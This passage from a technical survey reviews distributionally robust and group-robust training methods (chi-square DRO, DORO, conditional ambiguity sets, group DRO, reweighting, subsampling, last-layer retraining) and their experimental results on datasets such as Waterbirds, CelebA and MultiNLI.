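As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the chi-square worst-case loss in every round. With the radius from the previous section, $\tfrac12(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$, this loss is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha_{\min}$ of users.

The group must also stay above the minimum share from one round to the next. Suppose that no group's retention exceeds $\nu_{\max}$, that group $k$ supplies a share $\beta_k > \alpha_{\min}$ of new users, and that the service is no larger than these rates can sustain. Then the group stays above the minimum if

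$$\nu(R_k) \;\ge\; 1 - (1-\nu_{\max})\,\frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the minimum share is 10 percent and the maximum retention is 90 percent. A group that supplies 20 percent of new users must retain at least 80 percent of its members each round, while one that supplies barely more than 10 percent must retain nearly 90 percent. Worst-case training lowers the upper bound on the group's loss, but even the lowest achievable bound may be too high to meet this condition. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

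### Evidence from a simulation and from crowd workers

In one simulation, a linear classifier served two groups of equal size. One boundary worked well for both, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Each round brought 1,000 new users per group, and users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. With ordinary training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. Worst-case training, set to protect groups that made up at least 20 percent of users, kept the minority's accuracy at about 80 percent. The minority still got 75 percent accuracy when it made up 1 percent of users, although the guarantee did not cover groups that small.

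In a second experiment, on text autocomplete, Hashimoto and colleagues collected real people's reactions but simulated their departures. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They set the African-American English share at five levels from 10 to 90 percent and trained one model with each method at each level. Crowd workers, 50 for each combination of dialect and model and 1,000 in all, then each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues entered these answers into the retention equation.

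Worst-case training raised minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 70 to 85 percent. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly among users of Standard-American English. Minority users ended up more satisfied than majority users, apparently because they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words.

This evidence is modest. The workers typed in whichever dialect they were assigned, and nobody stopped using a service. The satisfaction question also asked how happy they were with the paid task, which is not quite the same as being happy with the suggestions. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss cases it protects may not come from the groups that have suffered discrimination.

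### Noise can look like a minority

Worst-case training also concentrates on mislabelled examples, so Hashimoto and colleagues left open in 2018 whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

In 2021, Zhai and colleagues showed that bad data can severely harm worst-case training. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training records. Two worst-case methods, CVaR and chi-square, were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated widely. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, the worst-case methods became stable and accurate. When they randomly flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, ordinary training performed slightly worse and the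 worst-case methods much worse.

The label flipping is convincing because the added errors are known to be errors. The removal is harder to interpret because it took out a fifth of the records, many of which may have accurately described people who did something unexpected.

Their method, DORO, discards the small share $\varepsilon$ of cases with the highest losses in each mini-batch, then applies the worst-case weights to the rest. In the earlier example with ten inputs, discarding the input with loss 6 reduces CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ from 4.5 to about 2.6, and training then concentrates on the inputs with losses 3 and 2.

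Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets. In CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, the task was to recognize blond hair. In CivilComments, which has 269,038 training comments from the internet, the task was to recognize toxic comments. The researchers measured accuracy on 4 overlapping groups in COMPAS and 16 in each of the others. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

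| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

The clearest gain is on CelebA, where CVaR with DORO scored 18 points higher than ordinary training on the worst group and about 2 points lower on average. The gains on COMPAS are tiny. On CivilComments, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two methods overlap.

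These results also depended on group labels. The training algorithms did not use them, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose settings and to decide which version of each model to keep. When they instead kept the CelebA model with the highest average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 45.8 percent for ordinary training, 45.4 for CVaR with DORO, 39.3 for plain CVaR and about 21 for plain chi-square. Keeping the model with the lowest CVaR did not help either, as CVaR with DORO then scored 39.8. The advantage over ordinary training therefore disappeared without group labels. A developer who can label a small validation set may still benefit, since that takes much less work than labelling all the training data.

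### When the discarded cases are real people

Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can fully solve the problem from the training data alone. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose model C has a loss of 10 on 1 percent of the training cases and 0 on the rest, while model D has a loss of 0.5 on every case. If the 1 percent are real people, C's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1, compared with 0.5 for D, so D is better. If they are corrupted records, C is better because it has no loss on any genuine case. The training data are identical in both situations, so any rule for choosing between the models from those data will be wrong in one of them.

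DORO with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ discards exactly those cases and picks C. If the cases are real, each of these people has a loss of 10 when they could have had 0.5.

Some groups in the experiments were so small that DORO could have discarded most of their members. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the CelebA training photographs, and the best setting discarded 0.5 percent of cases. The smallest group in CivilComments, toxic comments that mentioned religions other than Christianity and Islam, made up 0.37 percent of the data, and the best settings discarded 1 percent. Worst-group accuracy still improved, so the discarded cases probably did not come mainly from the worst-off group. On CelebA, though, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as DORO discarded more. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the peak, at 0.5 percent, is the true level of noise. It could also be the point where the harm from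 discarding real minority members began to outweigh the benefit of discarding errors.

DORO's guarantee does not rule out this failure. It caps the worst group's average loss at the larger of two quantities. One is three times the worst-case loss after discarding, and the other is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss. But a group with share $\alpha$ can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, whatever the training method. The cap is lower than that only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $\alpha/9$. For CelebA, this means discarding less than 0.1 percent of cases, about a fifth of what worked best.

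Later work has kept DORO's idea of discarding examples but criticized its algorithm. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a different robust method and analyzes its convergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean.

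### Limiting only what the features cannot explain

A ball over the whole joint distribution has another weakness. The adversary can spend its budget on people whose outcomes no model could predict, which makes the worst-case loss higher without changing what the model should do. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, a paper they revised in June 2026, propose a set that avoids this. They start from how people enter a sample. Among people with the same recorded features $x$, those with some outcomes $y$ may be more likely to take part than others, but only by a limited factor $\Gamma \ge 1$ relative to the average for those features. The deployment distribution $Q$ must then satisfy

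$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

The set allows nearly any covariate shift (a change in the mix of features) among the kinds of people already in the data, but it puts a firm limit on concept shift. At $\Gamma = 1$, it allows only covariate shift.

The worst case now has a separate CVaR for each value of the features:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid x] + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}(\ell \mid x).$$

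At $\Gamma = 2$, this is halfway between the average loss of people with those features and the average over the third of them with the highest losses. A flexible model can minimize this for every $x$ at once, so the developer doesn't need to know the mix of features in deployment. The developer does need to know it to train a linear model correctly, because a linear model can't minimize this for every $x$ at once.

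Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of people whom the model can tell apart. Outcomes are 4 or −4 for one kind and 10 or −10 for the other, and in both kinds the positive outcome is twice as common in the sample as the negative one. Ordinary training gives predictions of 1.33 and 3.33. If people with positive outcomes were more likely to join the sample, both predictions should move toward zero. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, the conditional set moves both to 0. A joint set, which keeps the density ratio of whole cases between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$, leaves the first prediction at 1.33 and lowers the second to 1.0. The adversary concentrates on the second kind because its errors are larger, so the first kind gets no protection.

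Sahoo and colleagues' main application was a real case of biased sampling, the online Household Pulse Survey. The survey had a response rate of 2 to 10 percent in 2021, and earlier research found that it gave implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression. They trained models on its 1.1 million responses to predict a 12-point anxiety and depression score from 44 features, then tested them on about 424,000 responses to a telephone survey with a 44 percent response rate. As $\Gamma$ increased, loss rose on the online survey and fell on the telephone survey, until $\Gamma$ became too large and the telephone loss rose too. The conditional set gave a lower telephone loss than the joint set at every $\Gamma$ they tried, with both linear models and neural networks.

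The telephone survey did not include the same score, so the score was estimated from another question using 2018 data from three states and Guam. Some of the apparent shift may come from that conversion. Comparing the two sets at the same $\Gamma$ is also imperfect, because the same value allows different shifts in each.

A second test avoids both problems. Sahoo and colleagues took records of 19,571 intensive-care patients, resampled the training data to distort the mix of lengths of stay, and tested on the original mix. Training with the conditional set lowered accuracy on the distorted data but raised it on the original mix. Training with the joint set gave much the same trade-off as ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the joint set put extra weight on patients whose length of stay no model could predict.

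The conditional set also gives more weight to high losses, so bad data is still a problem. But the set limits the damage, because a mislabelled record can get at most $\Gamma^2$ times the weight of a correct record with the same features. Sahoo and colleagues note that methods designed for corrupted data instead reduce the weight of high losses, so making a model more robust to one problem can make it less robust to the other.

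The right $\Gamma$, like the radius of a ball, cannot be determined from the training data. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that someone with data from two hospitals could train on each, test on the other, and see which values of $\Gamma$ help. This gives a rough estimate of $\Gamma$, provided the next hospital differs from these two about as much as they differ from each other.

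## Group DRO on birds, faces and sentence pairs

When a developer can name the groups, the ambiguity set can be much narrower than a ball around the training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three datasets that each contain a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. Group DRO barely helped on two of them until the researchers stopped the models from fitting the training data perfectly.

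### Groups built from a label and a spurious cue

Sagawa and colleagues made one group for each combination of label and cue.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious cue | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
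| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where it follows and contains a negation |

The researchers built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95 percent of landbirds against a forest. The cue in MultiNLI arose by accident. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences, and they used words such as "never" and "nobody" disproportionately in the contradictions.

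A model that relies on the cue can still have a low average error rate. In Sagawa and colleagues' presentation of the work, an ordinary model misclassified 3 percent of bird photographs overall, but 40 percent of waterbirds on land and 21 percent of landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 percent of the training photographs, so a 40 percent error rate there adds about half a percentage point to the average error.

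In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The ambiguity set covers this shift in group sizes, but not a new type of background.

### The algorithm

As before, the worst mixture consists of the worst group alone. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ is its weight in the mixture, then

$$\max_{q}\; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

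An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. As Sagawa and colleagues set it out, each step does the following:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and a random training example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example, multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
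3. Update the model with a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. Suppose $\eta_q = 0.01$ and four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each. If one group's loss stayed at 2 and the others' stayed at 0.1, the high-loss group would hold 69 percent of the weight after 100 visits to each group. In real training, its loss would fall as its weight rose, and the weight would then move towards whichever group now had the highest loss.

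Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss of the model averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof does not cover the neural networks in their experiments. The algorithm takes less than 5 percent longer to run than ordinary training.

### Training until the model fits every example

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard image network, and BERT, an early language model. Both were pretrained on other data and are overparameterized, meaning they are large enough to fit every training example. The researchers first trained them to convergence with the usual settings.

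Ordinary training reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy on every group in the training data. On the test data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0 percent with ordinary training and 76.9 percent with group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 65.7 and 66.4 percent, and on CelebA it was 41.1 percent with both methods. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, although group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds.

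The lack of improvement on CelebA follows from the objective. Losses are never negative, so a model with zero loss on every training example minimizes both the average loss, which ordinary training uses, and the worst-group loss, which group DRO uses.

The errors come from the difference between training and test loss, known as the generalization gap:

$$\text{test loss of group } g \;=\; \text{training loss of group } g \;+\; \text{generalization gap of group } g.$$

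Group DRO directly reduces only the training loss, which is already close to zero. A large model can memorize 56 photographs of waterbirds on land and still rely on the background when classifying a new one. Choosing an ambiguity set that contained the deployment shift was not enough, because the guarantee applies to the true distribution of each group and the model had learned from a small sample of it.

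### Regularization brings back the trade-off

Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms of regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. The first, an L2 penalty, adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second, early stopping, ends training before the model fully fits the training data. They stopped after one pass through the data for the image models and three for BERT.

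The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, to convergence | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, to convergence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
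| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, to convergence | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A regularized model cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong L2 penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7 percent of the worst group correctly on the Waterbirds training data and 40.4 percent on CelebA, while group DRO reached 97.5 and 93.4 percent. The penalty also narrowed the generalization gap, so most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to the test data.

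With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was about 1 to 3 points below that of ordinary training. The type of regularization also matters. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalties from 0.01 to 10 on MultiNLI, and none improved worst-group accuracy.

Comparing the two methods under the same regularization exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. Strong regularization made ordinary training much worse on the smallest groups, cutting its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 percent to 21.3 or even 6.7 percent. A developer who cared about those groups would not have trained an ordinary model with strong regularization.

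### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with a strong penalty, the generalization gap differed between groups. For the group DRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\},$$

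where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 but only 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. The small group now counts as the worst until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the large group's. The same adjustment would do nothing in ordinary training, because it would add a constant to the average loss.

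On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7 to 87.8 and the average barely changed. A constant that is too large overcompensates. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

### Comparison with the best ordinary model

For a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They also tested upweighting, which trains on all groups equally often regardless of their losses. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

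| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO beat the best ordinary model by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. These gains are still large, but the Waterbirds gain is less than half the 63 points found when both models used the same L2 penalty.

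Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the deployment mix differs from the training mix. In 1,000 bird photographs with the same mix as the training data, the ordinary model would make about 30 errors and the group DRO model about 65. Group DRO would do better on rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, but only 12 of the photographs would show that combination.

Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points below group DRO's on Waterbirds and 5.6 points below on CelebA, where the standard deviations were 2.8 and 2.3 points. These differences are too small to show that group DRO is better on images. But on MultiNLI, upweighting did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it favored the rare group at the expense of the others.

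Fixed weights can also fail in principle. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some choice of fixed weights has the model with the lowest worst-group loss among its solutions. Without convexity, there may be no such choice. A simplified version of their counterexample has two groups and three possible models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO picks the third model because its worst-group loss is lowest. Under any fixed weights that sum to 1, the third model has a weighted loss of 0.6 and the better of the other two has at most 0.5, so weighted training never picks the third.

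The tuning also required group labels in the validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set had the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues say tuning could be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data. In a separate CelebA experiment, they replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 training groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when they trained on those four groups directly.

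### Why the weights can stop mattering

The zero-loss argument shows that ordinary and worst-case training can share a solution, but they may still find different ones because an overparameterized model can fit the training data perfectly in many ways. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), who also developed DORO, prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in certain models the two methods reach nearly the same solution.

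Their theory covers generalized reweighting, which means any method that gives training example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and then reduces the weighted loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The weights can be fixed, as in upweighting, or change during training, as in group DRO, CVaR, chi-square training and DORO. Ordinary training is the special case with equal weights. Training over a Wasserstein ball is outside this class because it changes the inputs instead of reweighting them.

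The simplest case is a linear model $f(x) = \langle\theta, x\rangle$ with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each step changes the parameters by

$$-\eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i.$$

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can only move the parameters along combinations of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable setting of the parameters fits every example. Any method that drives the training loss to zero from the same starting point must end at that setting, however it weights the examples.

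Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with outcomes 1 and 2, and the parameters start at zero. The first input can change only the first parameter and the second input only the second, so training ends at (1, 2, 0). Giving the second example more weight makes the second parameter reach 2 sooner but does not change the final model.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the theorem with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. They also extended the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions of networks trained with and without reweighting shrinks to zero.

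Classification needs a different argument, because the logistic loss approaches zero without ever reaching it and the parameters keep growing. For linear models, the direction of the parameters converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain intuitively why weights do not affect this classifier. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it, and extra copies do not change which example is nearest.

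A small L2 penalty does not help much. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularized model's training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus an error that shrinks to zero as width grows. The penalty therefore makes a real difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In the six-image example, the three methods still converged to the same model with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10.

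This matches the pattern on CelebA, although the theorem is about loss, not accuracy. A model can classify nearly every training example correctly and still have substantial loss. With the strong penalty, the group DRO model classified 99.1 percent of the Waterbirds training photographs correctly. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a larger penalty allows the weights to matter but does not ensure that they help.

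The assumptions are strong. The model must be linear or an extremely wide, fully connected network, and it must be trained for a very long time with a small step size. Most of the results without regularization also require each example's weight to settle at a positive value. CVaR does not obviously meet this condition, since it gives zero weight to most examples at any one step. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for such wide networks may not transfer to ordinary ones, and that worst-case methods with early stopping can beat ordinary training on some easy tasks. They add that in benchmark studies of real applications, the methods brought no significant improvement even with early stopping.

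### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the loss function and not from the size of the model. Let $m$ be the margin, which measures how confidently the model gives the right answer. At large margins, the usual classification losses shrink like $e^{-m}$. Multiplying such a loss by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)},$$

which has the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from the margin. For a weight of 100, that is 4.6 units, which hardly matters once margins reach the hundreds. Wang and colleagues instead use a loss that shrinks like $1/m^a$ for some positive $a$. With $a = 2$, an example with a weight of 100 needs ten times the margin of an example with a weight of 1 to have the same loss, however large the margins become. They prove that the limiting linear classifier then depends on the weights.

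The heavier-tailed loss was tested on 2 percent of the CelebA training data, which left only 33 examples in the smallest group. Every model was trained until it fitted all the training examples, and the results were averaged over ten runs. Worst-group accuracy was 43.1 percent for ordinary training with the usual loss, 60.4 percent for group DRO with the usual loss, and 66.5 percent for group DRO with the heavier-tailed loss. Ordinary training on a subset with equal group sizes scored 72.1 percent, with a standard error of 8.6 points, so the new loss did not clearly beat this much simpler method.

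*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting* also suggests changing the margins directly. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) rescales the model's output scores to give minority groups larger margins. In Wang and colleagues' test, this method scored 51.3 percent on its own and 58.2 percent with group DRO, slightly below group DRO with the usual loss.

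Group DRO gained 17 points with the usual loss, about the same as the gain on Waterbirds at convergence. That is surprising if weights have no effect on models that fit all their training data. Perhaps training had not gone on long enough for the theory to apply. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that even linear models approach the max-margin classifier extremely slowly. A network can classify every training example correctly long before it gets there.

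### What early stopping changes

Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain why weights matter early in training even if they do not affect the final model. They analyze a simplified network in which some classes have $R$ times as many examples as others. In ordinary training, the network first learns to tell the large classes apart, then to separate large classes from small ones, and finally to tell the small classes apart. The last step takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long as the first. With weights proportional to one over the square root of class size, the ratio of these times is at most $\sqrt{2}$, however unequal the classes are. For $R = 10$, the ratio falls from about 3.2 to 1.1.

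They observed the same order in a small image network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Stopping between about step 70 and step 183 would therefore favor the reweighted model. The experiment used fixed weights on classes, so it supports this explanation of group DRO's results only indirectly.

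In Wang and colleagues' CelebA experiment, early stopping helped more than changing the loss. On a test set with equal-sized groups, early stopping raised accuracy from 79.3 to 84.9 percent with the usual loss and fixed weights, and from 80.7 to 84.0 percent with the heavier-tailed loss.

Regularization also matters in newer language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a group-reweighting method to Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Stronger regularization lowered the validation loss of every group in the main comparison and shrank the gap between the best and worst groups from about 0.12 to 0.08.

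## Reruns with balanced data, wrong groups and shifts inside a group

Group DRO helps small groups partly by giving them more weight. A developer can also do this without a worst-case objective, by balancing the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the gain balancing achieves by itself.

### Balancing the data

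Idrissi and colleagues tested two ways of balancing. Subsampling discards training examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often, like the upweighting that Sagawa and colleagues tried. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and trained a model five times with each. They kept the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data, in percent.

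| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO beat ordinary training by 7.0 points on average, and subsampling beat it by 5.3. MultiNLI accounted for all of group DRO's lead over subsampling. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2 percent, while group DRO and reweighting both averaged 81.3. Subsampling kept only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds photographs and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. A pass through the data took about 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO.

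Ordinary training also did far better than it had for Sagawa and colleagues, and group DRO's lead over it shrank from 41 to 7 points on CelebA and from 28 to 2 on Waterbirds. Both teams chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, so the wider search over settings is a likely reason for ordinary training's improvement.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest why MultiNLI is different. Negation words appear in only 7 percent of its training pairs, so a model gains little by relying on them and has to learn other features too. Balancing completely removes the link between negation and contradiction, but it leaves much of the data unused, both with subsampling, which keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and with reweighting and early stopping. Group DRO adjusts the group weights according to the losses, so it can correct for a weak cue more gently. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the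 finding that the worst-case objective helped most where equal group weights were a poor choice.

Subsampling also depended much less on regularization. When the researchers considered only models with a small L2 penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. The theory of reweighting predicts this for linear models, because unlike reweighting, deleting examples can change which ones lie nearest the boundary.

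All these scores relied on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, every method lost at least 10 points. Subsampling lost 10.4, group DRO 14.9, ordinary training 15.6 and reweighting 17.2. Group labels in the validation set alone helped more than group labels in the training set alone, since ordinary training with the former averaged 73.5 percent and group DRO with the latter averaged 65.6 percent. Balancing the classes, which also needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2 percent when the validation set had them.

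### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which uses weighted sums of those numbers to choose a label. Group DRO might improve either part.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that models already learn useful features from ordinary training. They trained a model on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on the normal test set was 38.4 percent. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a model trained on grey backgrounds. The model could recognize the birds, but it gave the background too much weight.

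Last-layer retraining discards the last layer of an ordinary model and fits a new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for group DRO. The corresponding figures were 88.3 and 88.9 on CelebA, 70.1 and 69.9 on CivilComments, and 74.7 and 77.7 on MultiNLI. The method needs group labels only for the held-out set, but it uses that set to fit the model as well as to choose settings.

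In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues then used the same procedure to compare the features that different training methods learn. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent with ordinary training and 90.6 percent with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each model, the scores were 91.1 and 90.0 percent. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models except on satellite images, where the test photographs came from later years than the training ones. Group DRO's advantage therefore comes mostly from how it weights the features, rather than from learning better ones.

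The same test helps explain why regularization matters so much. On CelebA, ordinary models trained without an L2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it, so the penalty improved how the models weighted their features but not the features themselves.

Retraining cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Retrained models could identify the vehicle reliably when the digit had predicted the label 95 or 99 percent of the time in training, but not when it had predicted the label perfectly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve performance on the worst group, but that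 the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious cues.

Earlier researchers had found that retraining helps even when the held-out set is a random part of the unbalanced training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attributed this benefit to group balance as well. Retraining did not beat ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels did so by balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the ordinary model got wrong.

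### Groups that do not match the cue

In these experiments, each group contained one combination of label and cue. A developer who doesn't know the cue may divide the data differently, and the ambiguity set may then exclude the deployment distribution even though the data include every combination.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a cue $S$ and a label $Y$, each 0 or 1. The two are unrelated in deployment. The training data form two groups, and the table gives the share of examples with $Y=1$ for each value of the cue.

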